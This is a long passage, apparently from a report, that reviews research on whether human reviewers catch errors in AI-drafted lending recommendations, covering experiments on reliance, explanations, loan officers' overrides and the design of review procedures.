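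Agreeing with a machine may also feel less like a personal choice. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research by Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, who found that people do not necessarily feel guilty when they follow a biased algorithm and compared this to obeying an authority. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on a study of ordinary office work by the consultancy BCG, which linked AI "employees" to sloppier human work and found that people were more likely to blame the AI for mistakes. In lending, the evidence on blame comes from interviews, which can't show how many overrides blame prevents.

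### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

Gaudeul and colleagues ran an experiment for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, to test whether human oversight prevents discrimination when an AI advises on loans or hiring. The results also show how closely professionals follow such advice.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for job performance. Each also received a loan of 100 points, worth 4.30 euros, which a pretend investment turned into 300. They could send any amount back to the lender, and on average they returned 108.

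The researchers then trained AI models to predict how each applicant had done. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an "interview" score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality. These models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 705 banking professionals and 706 human resources professionals chose between the applicants in each of twelve pairs. 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from a fair AI, and 477 saw grades from a generic one. Both AIs graded each of an applicant's characteristics and the applicant overall. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The bankers' pay depended on how much an applicant they had chosen repaid.

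Participants barely followed the advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one.

The bankers earned less by ignoring the advice. Those with the generic AI chose applicants who repaid 109.8 points on average, while following its recommendations would have brought 119.8. With the fair AI, the figures were 107.2 and 114.9. Bankers without any AI got 109.1, about what random choices would have brought. The models' advantage may be exaggerated because the researchers trained them on the same 528 applicants and kept no separate test group. Even so, the bankers showed no skill that would justify overriding the AI so often.

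Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that their participants displayed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The Commission's news article on the project, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), correctly states that people were just as likely to follow advice from either kind of AI, but it omits the 55% figure, so a reader could easily assume that they followed both closely.

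The result is evidence against the idea that professionals accept whatever a machine recommends. It applies less to a reviewer who has used the same drafting tool for a year, because participants received no feedback on how well the AI was doing and so could not build the trust that leads people to stop checking. They also saw a grid of pluses and minuses, whereas a reviewer reads several pages of argument.

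### How the advice changed bias

Even advice that people mostly ignored affected who got chosen. Without an AI, participants as a whole favoured women, although the bankers among them did not discriminate by gender, nationality or age. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. The generic AI shifted choices towards men, and among male participants it turned a preference for women into a preference for men. A small influence can reverse a preference that is also small.

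The results for nationality were different. The generic AI made participants less likely to choose Italians, and the fair AI left the German participants' bias against Italians unchanged, although its grades took no account of nationality. The final report is inconsistent about which participants the generic AI influenced most. One passage names the Italians, who had shown no bias against Italians on their own, and a later one names the Germans.

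Before making any choices, participants stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. Those who said they preferred women, for instance, chose more women, and this link was about equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. Human reviewers therefore added their own preferences to the AI's bias instead of filtering it out, and using the fair AI didn't remove those preferences.

Participants also had little insight into their own behavior. Their reported reliance on the AI was not significantly related to how often they had followed it. They rated the fair and generic AIs as equally fair, even though the researchers had told them the difference. A lender will therefore learn little by asking its reviewers whether they check the drafts.

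The researchers then interviewed thirteen of the participants for an hour each. Most liked using AI at work but believed they were better than it at judging individual cases and "soft" qualities, such as how someone came across in an interview. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Several put their employer's interests before their own view of what was fair. One said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy.

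These were volunteers, and too few to show how common such attitudes are. But their attitudes suggest that a reviewer may see exactly what is wrong with a draft and sign it anyway because they think the bank wants them to. More time or a better layout would not change that decision.

### Overriding the advice one disagrees with

Earlier experiments raised doubts about whether people can tell good advice from bad. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to make predictions about loan applicants and defendants awaiting trial with the help of an algorithm's risk estimates. Participants couldn't reliably judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. They didn't rely on the algorithm more when it performed better, and they used its estimates in a biased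 way.

*Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Chen's abstract for a NeurIPS talk, adds that seeing risk estimates made participants more averse to risk. In lending, even an accurate estimate could therefore lead to more refusals by drawing attention to the chance of default. The experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used online workers and numerical scores, whereas a credit memo gives a professional far more information.

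A more recent experiment by Zipperling, Deck and colleagues (2025), reported in *It's only fair when I think it's fair*, helps explain which advice people reject. Participants made an initial decision on each of ten credit applicants, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. Some had an AI with a gender bias and others had one without. The researchers measured gender bias as the difference between the approval rates for men and women, and compared each participant's bias with the AI's.

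Participants tended to consider an AI fairer, and to override it less, when its bias was closer to their own. For example, if a participant would approve 70% of men and 50% of women without AI, an AI with the same 20-point gap matches their bias exactly, while one that approves both groups equally is 20 points away. When the biases didn't match, the AI had less influence on how fair the final decisions were. An even-handed AI could therefore be overridden most by the people whose decisions it might have improved.

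Zipperling and colleagues could assign the AI's bias but not the participants', so people with a strong gender bias may also have differed in other ways that affected how they used the advice. The finding still fits what Gaudeul and colleagues' participants did with their own preferences. It also suggests how a reviewer can override drafts that should have stood. Someone who dislikes lending to restaurants may check every recommended approval for a restaurant line by line but sign the recommended refusals without reading them.

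### When explanations help and when they reassure

Unlike a bare recommendation, a drafted memo gives reasons. Those reasons can help a reviewer find a mistake, but they can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Experiments have found both effects.

Whether a reviewer checks a draft may depend on how long they expect to spend checking for each error they find. If tracing the bakery's cash flow takes 30 minutes and the reviewer thinks one draft in ten has a mistake there, they can expect to spend five hours per error. A fluent paragraph about the bakery's strong and stable earnings might lower their estimate to one draft in fifty, which raises the expected time to 25 hours. But if the draft instead listed the 120,000 as 100,000 from sales and 20,000 from an insurer, the check might take two minutes, or an hour and 40 minutes per error even at one in fifty. An explanation should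 therefore reduce over-reliance if it makes checking faster, and increase it if it only makes the reviewer feel that checking is unnecessary.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the most encouraging result with language-model text. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, which tests reasoning. Everyone saw an AI's predicted answer. Depending on their group, they also saw the predicted probabilities or an explanation written by either an expert or a language model.

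| What participants saw | Recovered from a wrong AI answer | Departed from a correct AI answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 27.5% | 37.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 35.0% | 45.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 36.2% | 31.7% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language-model explanation | 47.5% | 10.8% | 72.5% |

The middle columns correspond roughly to a detection rate and a needless override rate. The language model's explanations improved both, which a general increase in trust or suspicion could not do. Participants still failed to recover from more than half of the wrong answers.

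We can also infer from the figures that the AI was right on about 60% of the questions. In the group that saw only its answer, accuracy was 62.5% when the AI was right and 27.5% when it was wrong, and weighting these by 60% and 40% gives the overall accuracy of 48.5%. Always following the AI would therefore have scored about 60%, better than three of the four groups. Because the AI was wrong so often, participants had good reason to stay alert, which a reviewer lacks when the drafting tool makes one serious mistake in fifty memos.

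A reasoning question also contains everything needed to check an explanation of it, so a careful reader can spot a step that doesn't follow. The argument in the bakery's memo is logical, but it assumes that cash flow is 120,000. That figure is wrong, and the evidence against it is in another document.

*Confirmation bias* suggests that it also matters whether people see arguments for both sides, and a credit memo usually gives them for only one. Participants chose between two possible answers, and some first read arguments that a language model had written for each answer. When the model's own guess was wrong, these participants were more accurate than those who had seen no arguments. This analysis was exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not planned the comparison as a test. Overall, people working with the model were no more accurate than the model alone. The researchers also looked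 at 72 conversations in which people got the right answer despite the model's wrong guess. In 20 of them, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation and had not clearly retracted that support, so the person may have had little to correct.

Other studies have found that explanations increase acceptance regardless of quality. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. Sources that readers could check reduced reliance on incorrect answers and supported reliance on correct ones. A source presumably helps most when it plainly contradicts the claim. The bakery's accounts don't plainly contradict the memo, so a reviewer who follows its link to them may become more confident in the mistake.

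Explanations of how a model weighs an applicant's characteristics have a weaker record. Zipperling and colleagues showed some participants which factors mattered most to the AI, and this had no significant effect on how fair they thought the AI was. They also cite work by Schoeffer and colleagues, who found that highlighting parts of applicants' profiles did not change how often people overrode correct or incorrect recommendations.

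Such explanations can even mislead people about the model. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, every participant who had an AI saw a separate grade for each characteristic. In the interviews, several complained that the AI just added up the factors, whereas a person would see how age, income and education affected one another. The researchers point out that the models did combine factors in complex ways, but the simplified explanations hid this and gave participants a mistaken reason to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

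### Consistent mistakes

People seem better at noticing that a text contradicts itself than that it is wrong. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites evidence that users respond more to whether a language model's answers are consistent than to whether they are correct. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), a researcher who worked on a field experiment with real loans explains that evaluators added value mainly by overriding the algorithm where they noticed a "self-contradiction". Disagreeing too often made the decisions worse.

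This works against the bakery's reviewer, because the memo gives the same wrong cash flow figure, 120,000, in the summary, the table and the conclusion. If the table had shown 100,000, the reviewer would probably have questioned the difference. A drafting tool that checks its own text for consistency might remove that clue but leave the mistake in place, making it harder for the reviewer to catch.

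A memo is also rarely entirely wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that language-model outputs can be partly correct, which makes over-reliance harder to measure than when the machine gives a single answer. This probably also makes over-reliance harder to avoid. A reviewer who checks ten statements in the bakery's memo and finds them correct has some reason to trust the eleventh, which may be an incorrect cash flow figure.

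*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) measures how much false information planted in a model's responses ended up in people's finished work. Those who let little through tended to read the task carefully at the start, verify the response and then work more independently, while those who let more through kept returning to the model's text as they worked. The study doesn't establish that reading the task first reduced the errors, since careful people may be more likely both to read it first and to catch errors. But a reviewer who opens the bakery's file first at least has a chance of noticing the insurance payment before reading a memo that describes it as income.

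## Does a human decision-maker improve on the AI's recommendation?

A reviewer who misses many errors can still improve a lender's decisions if the mistakes they correct cost more than the ones they introduce. To find out, a lender would have to compare the loans it makes when a human decides with those it would have made by following the AI. Few studies of real lending come close to this comparison. In the closest one, the human's effect averages near zero but varies widely from loan to loan.

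### A lender that brought back its loan officers

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small business owners. Loan officers made its lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Because regulators capped interest rates, the company could not charge risky borrowers enough to offset the risk, and the AI rejected so many applications that the business fell short of its planned growth. The company then hired new loan officers to make the final decisions.

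The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to produce a due-diligence report that recommends approval or denial and proposes an amount, an interest rate and a term. It proposes terms even when it recommends denial. A loan officer reads the report, meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the customer officer who helped with the application, and then decides. The loan officer's task is similar to reviewing an AI-drafted memo, although the system relies mainly on conventional machine learning and uses language models only for some of its analysis.

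These officers often overrode the AI. In a sample of 18,490 loans approved in 2024, the AI had recommended denying 61%. The officers also lent more, for longer and at lower rates than the AI recommended. Their average loan was 161,846 yuan at 14.51% for about 25 months, while the AI's average recommendation was 126,947 yuan at 18.15% for about 17 months.

### The profit difference

Chen and colleagues calculate two profits for each loan. The actual profit is the borrower's payments, discounted to their present value at the interbank interest rate, minus the amount lent. The other is the profit the company would have made on the AI's terms. Since nobody lent on those terms, the researchers estimate it from what the borrower actually paid.

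In the worked example, the AI recommends a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approves 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower draws 100,000 and repays it, for a profit of 5,933 yuan. Because the AI's limit was half the officer's, the profit under the AI's terms is calculated as if the borrower had drawn 50,000, repaid it in the same pattern and paid the AI's higher rate. That gives 3,491 yuan. The difference, divided by the amount actually lent, is (5,933 − 3,491) / 100,000, or 2.44%, in the officer's favour.

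The officer's terms earn more here only because the loan is larger. The AI's terms earn 7.0% on each yuan lent (3,491 / 50,000), and the officer's earn 5.9%. The calculation in effect assumes that the 50,000 yuan left unlent under the AI's terms would have earned only the interbank rate, although the company might have lent it to another business.

Across all the loans, the average difference was −0.495% of the amount lent, so the officers slightly reduced profits. The median was 0.02%, and the officers did better than the AI's terms on 52% of the loans. A minority of very bad results pulled the average down. Even after the researchers trimmed the extremes, the differences ranged from −27.4% to 11.2%.

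In a May 2026 version of the paper, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that the officers did slightly better than the AI on average, reversing their earlier result with the same number of loans. They had originally priced the loans that the AI wanted to deny at the AI's own recommended rate, which was often so high that borrowers might have refused it. They now used the average rate on loans approved in the previous month, reasoning that the company would have lent the money elsewhere. The AI's average hypothetical profit fell from 13,377 to 12,109 yuan, while the officers' actual average stayed at 13,153. The average difference became 0.209%, the median 0.177%, and the share of loans on which the officers did better 57%. The new assumption is more realistic, but because changing one interest rate turned a small loss into a small gain, the safest reading is that the officers made little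 difference on average.

Neither version properly counts the losses that would have been avoided by following the AI's recommendations to deny loans. Liu (2026), discussing *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, objects most strongly to the assumption that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the AI's. Suppose the AI recommends denial but lists a fallback limit of 50,000 yuan. The officer lends 100,000, the borrower defaults, and the company loses 40,000. The calculation assigns the AI a loss of 20,000, even though denying the loan would have avoided any loss. The calculation also misses cases in which the borrower defaulted because the officer lent too much.

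### When the officers did better or worse

The comments officers wrote to justify their decisions mostly recorded soft information. For example, officers wrote that a client's son was willing to help pay the interest and that a client with a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff. The table shows how the profit difference, in percentage points of the amount lent, changed under various conditions in the December 2025 version.

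| Condition | Change in the officers' profit difference |
|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support | +0.86 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit | +0.60 |
| Comment is unusually long | +0.52 |
| Comment discusses the supply chain | +0.51 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.05 |
| Officer's rate is no higher than the customer officer suggested | −0.93 |
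| Officer is behind colleagues in number of approvals | −0.70 |
| Approval comes in the last working hour on Friday | −0.63 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.39 |
| Officer has little recent experience of the industry | −0.68 |
| Approval comes in the half hour before dinner | −0.37 |
| Approval comes at a peak hour | −0.24 |

On a loan of 100,000 yuan, family support is associated with an extra 860 yuan of profit from the officer's decision relative to the AI's. Chen and colleagues interpret the negative results as signs of favouritism, pressure to meet targets, complexity and fatigue. The company deliberately created that pressure by putting up a large screen in the officers' meeting room that showed everyone's approvals in real time. These conditions explain little of the variation in the profit difference. Each regression accounts for only about 1% or 2% of it, even with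 controls for the month, the industry and the individual officer.

The conditions were not randomly assigned, so some of the interpretations may be wrong. Officers usually lent more than the AI recommended, and the calculation uses the same repayment record for both amounts, so an officer tends to look good whenever the borrower repays. Borrowers with loans elsewhere may default more often, in which case the −1.39 reflects their risk rather than the difficulty of judging a complicated application. The researchers treated those other loans as a sign of complexity in December and of algorithm aversion in May.

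The sample also contains only loans that officers approved. If an officer learned in the meeting that a family was about to withdraw its support and refused the loan, the case would not appear in the data. Liu expects this to exaggerate the benefit of soft information, since the remaining comments are mostly favourable, and perhaps to understate the harm from personal ties. Liu suggests counting the applications that the AI approved and the officers rejected. If they make up less than 5%, the problem is small, but at 20% to 30% the findings about conditions would need stronger caveats.

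The evidence that favouritism and targets make decisions worse is stronger than the evidence on fatigue or on the value of a note about the borrower's son. In the May version, Chen and colleagues also estimated the effects assuming that borrowers would have drawn the same amount under either limit, up to the AI's maximum. Hometown ties and falling behind colleagues still had clearly negative effects, but the effects of family support and peak hours became too small to distinguish from chance.

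### A new way of assessing the officers

The company had no formal assessment policy when the officers started. They received a salary and a bonus, and the number of loans they approved mattered a great deal. On 1 July 2024 the company introduced a policy that gave equal weight to the number of approvals and the default rate on loans each officer had approved in the previous 12 months.

Soft information became more useful after the change, and hometown ties did less damage. In the May version, the gain associated with family support rose from 0.20 to 0.79 percentage points, and the loss associated with a hometown tie shrank from 1.57 points to 0.31, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the loss associated with being behind colleagues grew from 0.60 to 0.94 points, and the loss at peak hours grew from almost nothing to 0.60. Officers may have been examining each application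 more closely, which is harder to keep up when there are many applications, while the company still counted their approvals.

The policy applied to all the officers at once, so there is no comparison group. By the second half of the year, the officers also had six more months of experience with the AI, and the sample leaves out loans that had not yet matured, which probably removed more of the later ones. The change nevertheless suggests that a lender can improve human decisions without changing the software, by holding reviewers responsible for the quality of their loans. However, an officer can also lower the default rate by refusing good borrowers, and the rate doesn't capture those mistakes.

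### More discretion for trade creditors

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran a randomised experiment on trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and lets the business customer pay later. The 428 suppliers used a platform called Credit2B, whose neural network scored their customers and recommended a credit limit for each. At the end of November 2018, about half of the suppliers, chosen at random, received a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limits, with instructions to use it if they had private information about a customer.

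The suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommendations, but they didn't increase their total lending. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and shifted credit towards customers with lower scores. Late payment then fell 13% more in their portfolios than in the control group's. Because the slider was assigned at random, this is better evidence than the Chinese data that human discretion can help.

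The benefit came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. Suppliers with the slider did no better than the control group for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts. Costello and colleagues infer that the model could already learn much of what a person knows about a company with an online presence. Small businesses as a group may therefore need human judgement less than lenders have traditionally assumed.

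Discretion made payment performance worse where several suppliers competed for a customer. But the suppliers with the slider saw a much larger increase in orders, so they may have knowingly accepted late payment to win sales. The model only predicted payment, while the suppliers also wanted to sell goods. Someone who judged the suppliers only by late payments would have counted some of these commercial choices as errors.

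The researchers had only about two months of later payment data. The results may not apply to bank lending, because trade credit carries no explicit interest and a supplier learns about customers from their orders, as a bank may not. The control group could also depart somewhat from the recommendations, so the experiment compared more discretion with less and did not test people against full automation. Costello sits on the platform's advisory board.

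### People compared with machines

Other studies have compared people deciding without AI to a machine deciding alone. They help show what each does well, but they don't measure what a reviewer adds after seeing a recommendation.

In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, Liu (2020) used data from another Chinese small-business lender, which assigned borrowers to loan officers at random. All borrowers paid about the same interest rate, so the officers' main decision was how much to lend. Liu trained a model to predict repayment and estimated that giving the larger loans to the borrowers it ranked as safer would raise profits by at least 38%.

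The model used 147 variables that helped predict repayment, while individual officers used between 25 and 56. Officers also overreacted to striking bad news, such as a sharp fall in cash flow, and lent these borrowers too little. Experience didn't correct this and may have made it worse. But the same bad news prompted officers to find out more. They spent 77 minutes on such applications, compared with 68 on others, and the soft information they gathered predicted repayment better.

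Liu also tried to combine the two strengths by training the model only on loans from the officers best at gathering soft information. This version outperformed both the officers and a model trained on all the officers' loans. So an officer with mediocre overall results may still be worth employing for what they learn from borrowers, even if a machine would make better use of the accounts.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied a large US car lender that randomly assigned about 2 million applications to either human underwriters or an automated system, resulting in about 140,000 loans. The automated system's loans were 10.2% more profitable (an increase of 2.7 percentage points from 26.4%), and borrowers were 6.8% less likely to default on them (a decrease of 1.6 percentage points).

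Incentives explain part of the gap. The lender competes for loans from car dealers, and it required special approval and a higher rate for high-risk borrowers borrowing more than 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters approved a disproportionate number of risky loans just below 125%. Among loans in this range, those underwritten by the machine had a default rate 8 percentage points lower after three years. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* adds that people and the machine performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones.

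This complicates the common idea that machines should handle the easy cases and people the hard ones. A loan can be hard to judge because many figures interact, which favours a machine, or because the important fact isn't in the file, which favours a person who can ask about it. A car loan for a borrower with a low score and high debts is hard mostly because of the interacting figures. The bakery's loan was hard because of missing information for anyone who saw only the memo, but much less so for a reviewer who opened the bank statements.

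Research outside lending suggests something similar. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to do worse than the better one in decision tasks, and had better results when people created content. It also tended to do worse than the better one when that was the AI, and to improve on it when that was the person. The experiments date from before mid-2023, so they are limited evidence about today's language models. But a lender should still compare its reviewers' results with those of the AI alone, since reviewers who do better with the AI than without it may still do worse than the AI alone.

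ASU News reports that loan officers in Tian Lu's field experiment made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. There is much less evidence on language models. Su (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, registered a trial in which a random group of bank loan officers would use an assistant built from general AI models and the bank's past lending data. Su planned to run the trial from September 2025 to the end of September 2026, partly to test whether officers follow the assistant when it is more accurate and ignore it when it isn't.

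### When the past is a poor guide

A model learns from past loans, so a sudden change in the economy can make its predictions worse. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, tested this with US car loans from before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Some lenders automate more decisions above certain credit scores. At Nissan's finance company, the automated share jumps by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. Borrowers just above and just below such a cutoff are otherwise much alike, so a difference in their defaults can show the effect of automation.

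Before the pandemic, Khoei found no significant difference in defaults between automated loans and loans approved by people. After it began, automated loans were 9.1 percentage points more likely to default within two years. The size of that estimate is doubtful, because only 1.4% of all loans in the sample defaulted within two years. The method divides the jump in defaults at the cutoff by the jump in automation, which was small, so a half-point difference in defaults can produce an estimate of about nine points. The estimate also applies only to borrowers for whom the cutoff determined whether the loan was automated. Its direction is more credible than its size, because lenders that automated everything also did worse during the pandemic than lenders that used both methods.

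The human underwriters responded by making smaller loans for shorter terms. Khoei suggests that they also anticipated layoffs in the industries the pandemic hit hardest and gave less weight to credit scores that payment relief had inflated. Higher interest rates on the automated loans may explain some of the extra defaults.

During the pandemic, lenders with human underwriters sent them only slightly more applications, because the underwriters were already busy and hiring took time. A bank that wants human judgement in the next crisis therefore has to employ enough experienced underwriters in ordinary years, when they may add nothing measurable to its profits. The underwriters in the pandemic judged applications without full access to the reasons behind the automated result. A reviewer who receives a finished AI memo might be slower than they were to notice that conditions have changed.

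### Letting the machine decide, with a right of appeal

If people add little to routine decisions, a lender could let the AI make them, test the results regularly, and have a person reconsider any refusal that an applicant challenges. The law limits this in some places, as with consumer loans in the EU. But if people don't have to review every application, the lender can spend more time on applicants who have information to add to their files.

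Suppose the AI refuses 200 applicants, 20 of them wrongly. The careful reviewer from the earlier examples, who catches 60% of errors and needlessly overrides 10% of sound recommendations, reviews all 200. The reviewer corrects 12 of the 20 wrong refusals but also approves 18 people whom the lender should have refused, so 174 of the 200 decisions are right, compared with 180 if no one had reviewed them.

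Suppose instead that only applicants who appeal get a review, and that 10 of the 20 wrongly refused applicants appeal, as do 30 who were rightly refused. With the same error rates, the reviewer correctly approves 6 people and wrongly approves 3. This leaves 183 correct decisions, with a fifth of the work. The reviewer may do even better in practice, because an appeal can bring new information, such as a doctor's letter or a signed contract.

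But 14 people with sound applications still have no loan, compared with 8 when the reviewer checked everyone. The people who don't appeal may have the least time, confidence or experience of banks. An appeal also depends on accurate reasons. If the letter cites the bakery's collateral when the problem is its cash flow, the owner will appeal on the wrong point.

Hardly anyone appeals against an approval. The bakery's owner would have no reason to complain about getting a $400,000 loan based on a one-off insurance payment, even if the repayments later ruined the business. The lender would have to find wrong approvals through its own testing, so the right of appeal can't be the only safeguard.

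### The case for a human decision on every loan

Soft information is the strongest argument for having a person decide, but it mainly supports decisions by people who deal with the borrower directly. The Chinese officers met every applicant, and the suppliers on Credit2B dealt with their customers regularly. A reviewer who only reads the AI's memo has no such advantage. Software that can interview borrowers and record their answers may reduce the advantage even for officers who do hold meetings. Those officers would still have to judge whether to believe the borrower, and no study here compares people with current AI at that.

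A second argument is that applicants should be able to contest a decision before it harms them. An appeal may succeed too late for the applicant to buy the equipment the loan was meant to fund. The argument favours human involvement before a refusal takes effect, though not necessarily before an approval, and it requires somebody to listen to the applicant. A nurse whose income fell during sick leave gains nothing from a human reviewer who never asks why it fell, and might do better with an automated refusal and a quick telephone appeal.

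Some people also think it is wrong for a machine to refuse someone a home or a livelihood, however accurate it is. They want a person to take responsibility and be able to give reasons. Their objection is about legitimacy, meaning whether the applicant has good grounds to accept the lender's authority to decide, so profit figures can't refute it. But it doesn't justify rubber-stamping the AI's recommendation, because that gives the applicant only the appearance of human judgement.

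That is close to Green's objection that oversight policies legitimise faulty algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 such policies, adds that they create a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability. Under Green's institutional alternative, agencies would also have to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting it, and submit both that justification and their evidence on human oversight to public review.

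Poor working conditions may explain some of the failures. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. A lender can change its officers' schedules and caseloads, as well as how it assesses them. In the trade-credit experiment, suppliers with private information also improved on the algorithm, which counts against a general claim that people can't.

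Another reply is that Green wrote about governments, whereas a lender loses its own money when it approves a bad loan, so it has a reason to find out whether its reviewers catch errors. That incentive is much weaker for wrong refusals, which greatly harm the applicant, while the lender only misses out on a profit it never sees. Green's objection is therefore strongest for refusals, the decisions that people want human review to protect.

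Institutional oversight still requires people who can judge individual loans, because a bank can't tell whether its AI handles one-off income correctly unless they examine some of the files. Green's demand for evidence is still sound and applies equally to a right of appeal. A lender that hears few appeals and grants almost none can use the procedure to make a faulty system look fair, just as it can use a human signature.

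The case for automated decisions with appeal and testing is stronger for small unsecured consumer loans, where the file contains most of the relevant information and nobody meets the applicant. A human decision is worth paying for on a business loan like the bakery's if the reviewer reads the accounts, talks to the owner and can change the terms.

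## How should the work be divided between the AI and the reviewer?

Reading the accounts and talking to the owner take time, and a reviewer may do neither if the screen leads straight from a finished memo to an approve button. The lender decides how much time reviewers get and how the screen is designed, along with other steps between a file's arrival and the final record. Researchers have tested some of these design choices, mostly outside lending, and several promising remedies had disappointing results.

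### Which files need a full human decision

Few lenders can examine every file closely, so they need a rule for choosing which ones to examine. Kandikatla and Radeljić propose assessing the risk of each AI system and matching the human role to that risk, and bank loan approval is one of their examples. They didn't test this framework, and it applies to whole systems, whereas a bank also has to decide how closely to review each file.

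The traffic-light systems in German banks sort files, but only the yellow ones go to a risk analyst. According to HIIG, front-desk staff have no authority to decide when the signal is clear, so a file that turns green because of a wrong figure looks like an easy case. The European Union paper warns against assuming that automated systems will hand over unusual cases to a person. A system may detect high uncertainty and still carry on unless its designers have given it a way to do so.

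A lender can instead choose files for full review by facts that it checks separately from the draft, such as the size of the loan, a recent change in income, or documents that contradict each other. A narrow margin is another reason for a full review. The bakery needs cash flow of $112,500 to cover payments of $90,000 at the minimum ratio of 1.25. Its cash flow in the draft is $120,000, so an overstatement of more than $7,500, or about 6%, would reverse the policy result. A rule that sent every business loan with a margin below 10% to full review would have selected this file.

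The same rule would miss a borrower with 150,000 of apparent cash flow, of which 50,000 was a one-off. Adding some files at random would catch a few such cases. Sorting also affects the files it leaves out, because labeling a file "routine" amounts to telling the reviewer not to expect a problem.

### Evidence with or without a recommendation

A draft without a recommendation gives the reviewer no proposed outcome to start from.

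A recommendation may also discourage reviewers from admitting that they can't decide yet. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with no advice and no money at stake withheld judgement about 35% of the time. With AI advice, they did so 1% of the time, and still only 7% when money was at stake. For a loan officer, "I don't know" usually means asking for another document or phoning the owner. The bakery's reviewer needed to do one of these if the statements didn't make clear what the 20,000 was.

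The AI alone often does better than people do, and a lender whose AI is right more often than its reviewers would lose good advice by never showing them the AI's recommendation. A compromise is to show the recommendation only after the reviewer has looked at the evidence.

### A provisional view before the AI's

Under this arrangement, the reviewer opens the source documents, writes down a likely outcome and the main reason for it, and only then sees the draft. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for accountants, who would record an estimate, the evidence they considered and their confidence from 0 to 100% before the software shows them the AI's output. The paper reports no test of the procedure on users and leaves open whether it would reduce harmful reliance or entrench people's own mistakes.

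Deciding first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designs that make people think before they accept an answer. An early experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), compared three forms. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to request the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

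| | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost by using it. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that people under forcing did slightly worse when it was right, at roughly 67% against 72%. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and they did best against wrong advice in the designs they liked and trusted least. The three forms of forcing didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

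*To Trust or to Think* also cites earlier research, some of it on predicting loan defaults, in which people made better decisions if they decided for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation. More recent experiments on when to show the advice have had less consistent results.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, and asked for their opinion of the product after each. The researchers estimated that the summary moved opinions towards its verdict by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came first, and by about 0.4 when the reviews came first. The reviews had much the same influence in either order. Participants often underestimated how much the summary had swayed them. The experiment measured influence rather than accuracy, because opinions about products have no right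 answer. Still, a credit memo summarises the borrower's documents much as the AI summary did the reviews, which is a reason for the reviewer to read the documents before the memo.

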